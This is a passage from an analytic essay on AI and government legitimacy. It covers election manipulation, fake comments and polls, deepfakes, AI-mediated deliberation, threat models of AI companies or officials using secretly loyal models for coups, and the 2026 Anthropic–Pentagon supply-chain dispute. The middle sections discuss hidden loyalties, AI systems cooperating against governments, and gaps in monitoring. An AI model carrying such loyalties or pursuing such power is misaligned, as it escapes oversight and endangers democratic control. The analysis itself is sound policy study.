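The judges did not identify any AI system, deepfake or foreign state, or estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. AI was involved on a broad definition, since platforms use machine learning to recommend videos. But the judges described abuse of a recommendation system, which people can exploit with ordinary fake accounts. InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry site, reports that TikTok removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians, but removed the largest, with over 27,000 accounts, only after the first round.

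Several summaries blur the difference between what was alleged and what the Romanian court found. According to OSW's *Romania* (2024), the court said that Georgescu had used AI to manipulate the vote. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, lists improper use of AI among the court's findings. Even the European Court of Human Rights, in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), wrote that one candidate's use of digital technologies and AI had created a clear inequality, where the Romanian judges had mentioned only digital technologies. The European judges did not examine the evidence themselves. They rejected Georgescu's complaint, mainly because the right to free elections he relied on covers elections to legislatures, not to Romania's presidency.

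The annulment raises its own legitimacy problem, because the court threw out millions of votes based on intelligence that had been public for two days. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, later set out standards for such cases in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). It said courts should state the violations and the evidence precisely, and should not rely solely on classified intelligence. The commission did not assess the Romanian ruling, but the ruling fits those standards poorly because it cites the intelligence notes without setting out the evidence behind them.

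In Beetham's terms, breaking campaign rules is a clear ground for calling a victory illegitimate, and a court can check for violations such as unlabelled advertising and hidden spending. That made the case easier to judge than one in which a candidate followed every rule and used a persuasive chatbot. The case shows that covert online campaigning can get an election overturned, but it does not show that AI changed the result.

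### What officials learn about public opinion

Officials also rely on letters, consultations and polls to learn what people want, and AI can imitate all three. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested AI-written letters using GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. They emailed roughly 7,200 US state legislators about 35,000 letters on six issues, some written by people and some by the model, and compared the reply rates. They detected no difference on three issues, and on the other three the reply rate for the AI letters was only about two percentage points lower.

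The experiment shows that legislators' offices could not reliably screen out machine-written letters even before ChatGPT existed. Replies are not evidence that the letters influenced anyone, because an office can reply politely and ignore the argument. Today's models write much better, so the small gap in reply rates from 2020 has probably narrowed, although offices may have become more suspicious.

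Public comments on proposed regulations were easy to fake even before AI could write them. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them under invented names. Much of the fake material repeated the same few texts. In 2019, a Harvard student named Max Weiss showed that AI could avoid this repetition by using an early language model to submit 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho. These made up more than half of the comments received, and people who later tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance.

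Variety among comments matters because US agencies are supposed to weigh their substance, not count them like votes. An official can set aside a million copies of one letter after reading it once, but might have to answer all of a thousand different letters, each with its own plausible facts. The agency then has to spend time on fictional objections and may start to discount real ones, both of which reduce the influence of citizens who write in good faith.

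Coordinated AI personas could mislead officials about what the public thinks. A persona is an invented person with a name, a history and opinions, and one operator could run thousands that post, reply to each other and adapt to what works. In 2025, it emerged that researchers from the University of Zurich had used AI accounts to post more than 1,000 comments on a Reddit debating forum without telling its users. The invented identities included a trauma counsellor and a victim of sexual assault. An official using the forum to gauge public opinion could have mistaken these comments for the views of real people. Few officials judge opinion by a single forum, but journalists and party staff often treat online reaction as a sign of what voters want.

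Polls are supposed to correct for noisy minorities, but many pollsters now recruit people online, where AI can pose as respondents. Sean Westwood, a political scientist, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the standard checks for careless or automated answers. He calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake responses to each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election would have changed which candidate was ahead. So few were enough because most of those polls showed a very close race. His result matters for research on legitimacy as well as for campaigns, because researchers use surveys to measure perceived legitimacy.

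An AI-written letter can express a real person's view. In one of the chapters that Pournaras and colleagues introduce, Sharoff argues that public debate favours people who know the right vocabulary, and that AI could help others turn their experience into arguments officials will take seriously. A tenant who asks a chatbot to improve her letter about damp housing is still telling her council about a real problem. An agency needs to know whether a real person holds the view, so it would do better to check who is writing than to run software that tries to detect AI text. Pollsters can recruit people by post, and legislators can meet randomly chosen constituents in person. These methods are slower and more expensive, and identity checks reduce privacy, which is a particular concern for people who want to criticise the government.

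### Losing trust without any manipulation

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the way the existence of deepfakes helps dishonest people dismiss real evidence as fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. Reporters and thousands of other people had been there, so the claim was easy to disprove. A secret recording of a politician taking a bribe would be harder to authenticate, because few people would have witnessed the event.

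Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing true stories as misinformation. In five survey experiments, over 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals, and some then read a denial of this kind from the politician. The false denials raised support for the politician and worked better than apologising or staying silent. They were effective when participants read about the scandal, but had little effect when participants saw a video. The experiments came before convincing AI video was easy to make, so video evidence may now be less effective at countering false denials. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media, which is evidence against the idea that each false denial makes people doubt everything.

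Deepfakes that fail to fool people may still make them less certain. In a 2020 study, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 British participants versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video was more likely to leave people unsure what to believe than to deceive them, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Some of that caution is sensible, since social media does contain fakes, but it becomes harmful when people doubt a properly certified election result as much as a forged video.

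People may also lose trust in democracy because of what they expect AI to do to their jobs. Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs analysed survey answers from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI was replacing human workers were less satisfied with democracy. General pessimism could explain both views, so the researchers also ran experiments in Britain and the United States. Participants who read that AI would replace workers trusted democracy less than those who read that it would create jobs, and were less willing to get involved in politics around AI.

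The experiments support a causal effect, but they measured attitudes shortly after people read a text, and the texts contrasted more sharply than most news coverage does. If the effect lasts, people could come to see their government as less legitimate long before AI replaces many workers or weakens citizens' economic leverage. Lower political involvement would make this worse, because the people most worried about AI would do less to influence how their government handles it.

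In each of these cases, a government's right to rule could be intact while belief in it falls. This is the reverse of the government that won through altered counts nobody noticed. Exaggerating AI's influence is therefore harmful too. If people hear that AI stole Romania's election when the court found no such thing, some may conclude that voting is pointless, and a warning meant to protect elections will have reduced trust in them. Officials who warn about AI need to say which recording is fake, who made it and how they know.

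### AI as a mediator

AI might also strengthen input legitimacy by helping people with different views find common ground. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published tests of a system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person wrote an opinion privately, and a language model drafted several statements that might represent the group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

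The researchers tested the system with more than 5,000 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also gave weight to minority objections instead of just repeating the majority's view. The system produced similar results in an online citizens' assembly with members chosen to reflect the British population.

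A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants with some incentive to do well, not professionals. Scale may be the greater advantage, since a city could run hundreds of such groups at once for the cost of a few with trained staff. But the system does not check facts, so a group can agree on something false. An agreed statement also has no effect unless officials respond to it. If a council ran a popular online assembly and ignored the result, people might become more cynical than if it had never held one.

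Pournaras and colleagues describe a tension between scaling up deliberation and keeping it authentic. The persuasion experiments give reason to worry about authenticity. A model that can move people 12 points by arguing openly might also move them by choosing which objections to include in a summary, and participants who miss false claims would probably miss a slanted summary too. Organisers could guard against this by publishing every draft, letting members edit the wording, and running the same opinions through models from different companies to see whether the summaries lean in different directions.

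## Whether a company or a small group could use AI to overpower a government

Elections and fair procedures can give a government the right to rule, but it can enforce its laws on everyone only while no private group is strong enough to ignore them. Wealth alone does not make a company that strong. In *Fireside Friday* (2021), the historian Bret Devereaux explains that the "megacorporation" of science fiction is defined by its use of force. It has its own soldiers, and it either enforces its own law or ignores the state's. No AI company has an army, but some writers think advanced AI could give a company, or a few officials, power similar to an army's with far fewer people.

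### Cotra's argument

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts from the claim that people will need AI to protect them from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. In one of her examples, which is already real, AI systems can find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to find and patch them in time. She adds that if AI made fraud faster and subtler, auditors would need AI to detect it, and if drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, the police would need drones and AI surveillance of their own.

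Her second premise is that a small lead could become a large one. The top AI companies have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. But if AI took over AI research and sped it up enormously, a lead of a few months would represent much more progress. The leading company's AI might then become too capable for competitors' systems or ordinary institutions to defend against. If that company were Anthropic, for example, people might have to rely on its model, Claude, for protection against Claude itself.

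Finally, the police and the armed forces would depend on this one supplier. If the company had trained its AI to obey its own chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, Cotra thinks it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Both could happen while humans still control the AI. Cotra treats loss of control as a separate danger, in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries might even cooperate against both governments.

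The first premise supports Cotra's conclusion less than it seems to, because a defender that needs AI may not need the best AI. A hospital defending its network can inspect its own systems, fix flaws before anyone attacks and disconnect its most important machines. An older model from another company might be good enough for that, especially if the hospital could run many copies. Cotra's conclusion holds only if the best AI is so far ahead of other models that these advantages no longer matter.

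An AI company would gain political power from supplying a government only if the government had no adequate alternative, the company kept some control over the model after selling it, and officials could not detect or remove that control. Dependence on one supplier is not enough. Governments already buy some weapons from a single manufacturer, but the pilot controls a fighter jet whatever the manufacturer wants. A government that ran an AI model on its own computers could stop the company from switching it off or changing it, but this would not remove a loyalty that the company had trained into the model before delivery.

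### How much a short lead is worth

Suppose that AI capability doubles every d months, and that the second-best company follows the same path as the leader, L months behind. The leader makes L/d doublings in that time, so it is ahead by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

| Doubling time (d) | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
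| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |

If one company is three months ahead of the next, it has only a small advantage when AI capability doubles every year, but its AI is eight times as capable as its rival's when capability doubles every month.

The formula applies only when the pace is steady. If the pace changes, the exponent is the number of doublings the leader has made in the last L months. Suppose that capability normally doubles every year, but doubles every month during a six-month burst before some bottleneck restores the old pace. A company with a three-month lead is 1.2 times as capable as its rival when its burst begins. After three months it is eight times as capable, and it keeps that advantage until its burst ends. Three months later the rival has finished the same burst, and the company is again 1.2 times as capable.

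A very large advantage could therefore be temporary, and the danger would depend on what the leader did with it. The leader might use the time to stop others from catching up. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, an organisation that researches the transition to advanced AI, mentions sabotage, persuasion and force as ways to do this.

The formula also leaves out several things that would limit the leader's power:

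- **Physical production.** AI might design a better drone in a day, but a company would still need factories, materials and test flights to build an air force.
- **Leaks.** Employees change jobs, competitors copy ideas and spies steal models, all of which shorten the lead.
- **Shared suppliers.** Competitors buy chips from the same few manufacturers, so the leader can't easily get many more of them just because its software is better.
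- **Diminishing returns.** An AI that is eight times better at finding software flaws gains little once defenders have fixed most of them.

The analysis also omits one effect that would widen the lead: a leader that earned more from its better models could buy more computing power. Capability has no natural unit, so nobody can infer from a factor of eight alone whether a company could defeat an army.

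Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal* addresses whether a small group could overpower a government by looking at how quickly AI would speed up physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. On the fast view, AI that automates its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and soon afterwards produces technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires automating the physical work of making chips and data centres, so the transformation takes years. Many sceptics expect only a modest acceleration, or none. Cotra thinks a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it meant a lead of centuries in weapons.

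For a six-month lead to be worth even a century of progress, technology would have to advance 200 times as fast as it used to. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks progress might become only about ten times faster, which would make a six-month lead worth five years (interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*). That would be a valuable military advantage, but a national army with far more equipment and people might well survive it.

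Davidson also thinks there is a roughly 50–50 chance that bottlenecks will slow AI's improvement of its own software. This is an informed guess, since no company has yet completed the process. Cotra's second premise is therefore possible, but the extreme version she needs is much less certain than the claim that AI will speed up research.

### Coups with few accomplices

Like established rulers, people who try to seize power need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or expose the plot. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They describe three main dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to capabilities such as hacking or military planning.

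Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal would stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 cooperate is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI replaces 95 of them, the chance that the remaining five cooperate is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Real soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so their decisions are not independent, and a real coup can survive some refusals. But the example shows why replacing people could matter even if nobody became more willing to break the law.

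Officials attempting a coup would start from a very different position than a company would. A president already commands the army, and many citizens accept her orders because voters elected her. To overthrow the constitution, she would mainly need subordinates who did not refuse illegal orders. She could introduce obedient AI openly, presenting it as a way to save money. Davidson told Gultasli that officials today often delay or question an order even when its legality is merely unclear, so replacing them with AI would remove that restraint too.

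A chief executive trying to overpower a government would control the AI but have no legal authority over anyone outside the company. He would need to build a hidden loyalty to himself into systems that the government bought, or build weapons without the government noticing. Most citizens would not recognise his claim to rule, so he would have to rely heavily on force or keep elected politicians in office as a front.

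Protecting against one kind of coup can make the other easier. If the government took full control of a company's models, the chief executive could no longer use them to seize power, but the president might then have the obedient systems she needed to seize power herself. The president and the chief executive could also work together, with the president supplying the legal orders and the chief executive supplying the AI.

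### What the state can do about it

Governments have far more force than AI companies. Forethought concludes that a private company is less likely to become a de facto world government than a project run by one or more governments. The company's home government could monitor it and, once its growing power was clear, use or threaten force to take control. Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's post, also thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

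This is a strong objection, but Forethought's ranking is only comparative, so a private company could be the least likely of the three and still be dangerous. It also would not need to rule the world to coerce one government or install a friendly leader. Forethought published the note as unfinished work and describes its policy conclusions as weakly held.

The most doubtful part of the objection is the assumption that officials could monitor the company. Davidson told Gultasli that people can see a new data centre going up over months or years, while a company could improve its algorithms on existing chips without outsiders noticing. It might also keep its best models for itself, because using them for research could help it more than selling them. To step in when a company becomes too powerful, officials have to know what its models can do, so they would need access to its internal test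 results before any burst of progress began.

A government's control of territory is harder for a company to get around. The company's data centres need land, electricity and cooling, and the government can cut the power or send in the police. Better software would not protect the company from this unless the company had already built armed robots or could move its AI elsewhere. However, hospitals, banks and the army may depend on the same data centres. A government that relied on a single supplier might disable its own services by shutting that supplier down, and the company would know this. Keeping a second supplier, or older systems that still worked, would make the threat to cut the power more credible.

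Controlling the chip supply would help less in an emergency. According to Davidson, TSMC in Taiwan makes about half of the world's advanced AI computing capacity, and no other company can match the Dutch firm ASML's machines for making advanced chips. A government that cut off new chips would slow the construction of future data centres but would not affect those already running. If the dangerous period lasted only six months, it might end before the shortage had any effect.

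Most governments have neither source of power. A country that buys its AI from an American company cannot send its police into a data centre in Virginia. Davidson is mainly worried that the US government could cut off its allies, and he suggests that the allies negotiate for "kill switches" that could disable American data centres if that happened. He thinks this would deter the United States from breaking its promise to share access. The proposal shows how dependent he expects buyers to become. Persuading the US government to accept such switches would be very difficult.

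### The East India Company

At least one private company has taken control of governments before. The English East India Company was founded in 1600 as a trading company under a royal charter. The Crown later allowed it to raise its own forces, make peace and mint money. In 1757 it defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal, and from 1765 it taxed 10 million Bengalis, about twice the population of England.

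*Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces how the company's managers and shareholders understood this power through the records of 16,740 of their meetings. At first they treated it as a privilege granted by the Crown and later renewed by Parliament. After the conquest of Bengal, they claimed it as the company's own right.

The East India Company left Bengal's government in place. It kept real control but restored a former nawab to the throne in 1763, partly because other Europeans might have refused to recognise a company as Bengal's ruler. A modern government could lose its authority in a similar way. Ministers could stay in office and elections could go ahead while a company controlled the systems that collected taxes and directed the police.

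British politicians also found the company hard to control. Sending a letter to India and getting a reply took ten months, long enough for company officials to start a war and make peace before London could respond. Government officials dealing with AI that works much faster than they do could face a similar delay. About 40% of members of Parliament also held shares in the company, according to an August 2026 essay by the historian William Dalrymple, as reported by Common Dreams.

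War made the East India Company harder to discipline. In 1782, Parliament called for the removal of Warren Hastings, the governor-general. The company's directors agreed, but changed their minds when he gained ground in a war against the Marathas, a rival Indian power. A government in an AI race with another country might be equally reluctant to punish the company putting it ahead.

Parliament increased its oversight of the East India Company in 1773, when the company needed a bailout of £1.5 million, and in 1784 forbade it to pursue schemes of conquest. Hastings continued to authorise wars. The British government took over India's administration only in 1858, after a large rebellion. Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations", and the British state eventually did, 85 years after the 1773 law.

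The East India Company is a poor precedent for a company overpowering its own government, because it never overpowered Britain's. It conquered distant states while the Mughal Empire was breaking apart, and its directors remained subject to Parliament. The largest AI companies likewise have their managers and most of their data centres in the country whose government is best able to control them. The precedent is therefore more worrying for governments that buy AI from abroad, whose position is closer to Bengal's than to Britain's.

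Second, the company's power depended on people. Its army grew to about 200,000 soldiers, twice the size of Britain's, and the 1857 rebellion began when its Indian soldiers mutinied. AI could remove this dependence. Dalrymple acknowledges that technology companies have no armies, but notes that the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI reserve officers in June 2025. This may give them influence in government, but reserve officers take orders from the state, so it is weak evidence that companies are acquiring military power of their own.

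### Selling what a company uses itself

Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally. A company could still be the best at building AI, but others would have access to its best models. In the lead formula, the delay before the company had to start selling would replace its lead over competitors. If capability doubled every month, a three-month lead would make the company eight times as capable as everyone else. If it had to sell each model within two weeks, it would be only about 1.4 times as capable as its buyers.

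The rule would need to cover quantity and price as well as access. A company that ran a million copies of a model for its own research, but sold customers only enough computing power to run a thousand, would still have most of the advantage. If everyone bought the leading company's model because it was the best, they would depend more on a single supplier, so the rule would not protect them from secret loyalties in that model.

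A duty to sell to anyone could also give dangerous models to people who would misuse them. Davidson notes that Anthropic reportedly avoided a wide release of its model Claude Mythos because it was so good at hacking. A narrower rule could require companies to sell to governments, competitors and vetted organisations that defend important systems. Legislators would have to choose the buyers, because a company could otherwise exclude anyone who might challenge it.

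Cotra also considers trying to keep several companies at the same level, but she thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave them less time for safety work. A company with a three-month lead can stop for up to three months to test and correct its models without being overtaken. If capability doubles every month, cutting that lead to one month reduces the company's advantage from a factor of eight to a factor of two, but also leaves it only one month for safety work. A duty to sell could have the same effect if competitors used the leader's models to catch up.

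Slower progress would reduce this conflict. If capability doubled once a year, a company could have three months for safety work while being only 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival. Nate Sharpe, another reader of Cotra's post, asked whether it would be better never to build AI that matches human researchers. Either approach would need to bind every leading company, because otherwise the careful ones would fall behind.

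### Training AI to obey the law

Cotra's other proposal is to require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) develop a similar idea in detail in *Law-Following AI*. They want AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for but to refuse illegal actions, especially when working for the government. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A law-following agent would refuse to help a chief executive sabotage the army or a president arrest her opponents without legal grounds.

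*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law of agency assumes people who act for others must still obey the law themselves. An accountant who forges records on her employer's orders, for example, has still committed a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues would extend this principle by placing legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring developers to design them to comply. They propose this in addition to holding companies and users liable for the harm their AI causes. Liability works badly in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

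Earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current AI can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. Future agents could look up the relevant law, follow changes to it and consult a lawyer in difficult cases. But O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect AI agents to obey the law by default, even when the agents know what it requires.

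The law may also be a poor guide. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when one person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. Many crimes also depend on intent, a concept that is difficult to apply to software. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming they reached a consensus.

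The hardest cases arise when the people seizing power also influence the law. A president might persuade a compliant legislature to postpone an election, or appoint judges who approve her emergency powers. An AI agent that refused only clearly illegal orders would help her carry out each step. Human officials might delay or resign, even if they could not prove that she was breaking the law. Law-following AI would be safer than AI that obeys every order, but it would provide less protection than officials who were willing to resist.

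AI agents with more freedom to resist could refuse lawful orders because they disliked them, and so overrule an elected government. A reasonable compromise would be for agents to refuse clearly illegal orders and refer serious but doubtful ones to a court or to several human officials. Referral would slow some decisions, so legislators would have to decide in advance which orders were serious enough to require it, such as orders to use force against citizens or suspend an election.

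None of this works unless outsiders can check how a company has trained its models. Cotra wants a third party to verify compliance with both of her rules, and she wants internal controls that would make it difficult for the chief executive or anyone else to train a model secretly. Testing a finished model might not be enough, because a loyalty could stay hidden until a particular person gave an order. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding it if they could also examine the training data and the records of who had changed the model. They would need to be independent of the government as well as the company, since a president who controlled them could have them approve a model secretly loyal to her.

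## What happened when governments and AI companies clashed

Several disputes in 2026 tested whether democratic governments can still make AI companies comply with their demands. A government that succeeds has shown that it has power over a company, but whether it used that power legitimately depends on what the law allowed and how officials reached their decision.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

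US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

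That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

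Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Alternatively, Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The department was thus threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

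Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began complying the same day. The government's personnel office, for example, blocked access to Claude.

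### Two courts and two statutes

The department made the designation formal on 3 March under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government within weeks. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred the agencies from carrying out the president's directive "in any manner" while the case continued. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The law in this case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. It requires the secretary to consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. It does not let him ban defence contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier.

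The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated 2 March, three days after the public announcements. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim, because Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. It argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

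Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, which violated the Fifth. Her ruling still allows the department to buy AI from whomever it likes and to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority to issue the directive.

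The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the second law. In April it had refused to suspend the designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

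The statutes differed mainly in their wording. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority therefore did not require hostile intent, and found it enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations. It also held that the department's failure to follow the required steps was harmless error, and that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

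Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Lin had found similar evidence weak. The refusals she examined came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation at issue. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law too.

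| | California ruling, 27 August | D.C. Circuit ruling, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Skipped procedures | Serious enough to help void the designation | Harmless |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans blocked | Department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

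Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government "only had to win once" to create legal risk for contractors that rely on Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The prediction is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which are too few to support a confident forecast.

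### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The dispute is poor evidence that AI companies have become more powerful than the state. Federal agencies cut Anthropic off within days, and the company responded with lawsuits. It told the court that restoring the bans would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The government obeyed Lin's temporary order for more than five months while contesting it, so both sides treated the courts' decisions as binding.

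But the department did not get the unrestricted use of Claude it had demanded. It could punish Anthropic for refusing more easily than it could make the company comply. It also still wanted Anthropic's products. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. A government that needs a supplier's best model will harm itself if it carries out a threat to stop buying from that supplier.

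Both sides claimed to be defending democracy. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This argument from input legitimacy has force, since nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a practical version of it for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

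Hegseth's complaint about a corporate "veto" is weaker when the military can buy from someone else. He told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's terms limited what the department could do with Claude, but they could not stop it from running the same operation with another company's model. If one company's AI were far ahead of the rest, though, its contract terms could in practice determine what the military was able to do, and the complaint would be much more serious.

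The phrase "all lawful uses" also makes the department's position sound more democratic than it was. A use can be lawful only because legislators have not yet considered what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might be free to combine millions of people's purchased location records because Congress never had reason to ban something analysts could not do by hand. Until Congress acts, either the company or the executive sets the limits, and neither has the mandate of a legislature. This is an example of premise 3 of the main argument, that institutions may adapt too slowly.

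Even if the department was right about who should decide, it could have enforced the decision wrongly. Lin found that the president's directive and the first designation failed Beetham's test that power must follow established rules. The D.C. Circuit found the second designation lawful even though the department had skipped required steps. Seventeen former national security officials from both parties objected to the skipped steps in a brief supporting a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes them as saying that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext". They warned that any future administration could punish a company that fell out of favour, and that developers would have less reason to adopt safeguards. The officials are not neutral, since many served under presidents of the other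 party, but the order of events they describe matches the dates in the court record.

The ruling could affect companies that have never dealt with the Pentagon's AI programme. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. This gives the executive more power over companies. It also weakens the rule of law if a supplier cannot tell in advance which contract terms will get it excluded.

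### An order and a request in June

The government has also influenced which models the public can use. In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 after a government request. Both cases suggest that frontier developers cannot ignore the state. The companies restricted these models even though they were among their most advanced products and delaying or restricting a product reduces sales.

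An order and a request raise different problems of legitimacy. An official has to sign an order and name the legal authority for it, and the company can ask a court to check whether that authority exists. A request needs no legal authority, so a court may have nothing to review. But companies can still find requests hard to refuse. OpenAI sells to the government and depends on its goodwill, and it had seen agencies cut off a competitor four months earlier. It may have agreed with the request, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it agreed or was afraid to refuse.

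Also in June, the president ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before their public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this as an apparent response to the models' cybersecurity risks. Such a system could be useful because officials would learn what a model can do while there was still time to act. But if they then blocked releases through private pressure, the public would not know what standard they had applied or whether they had treated competitors alike. Publishing a short statement after each review, with the decision and the general reason for it, would fix part of this problem without revealing dangerous details.

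### Intrusions that officials learned about late

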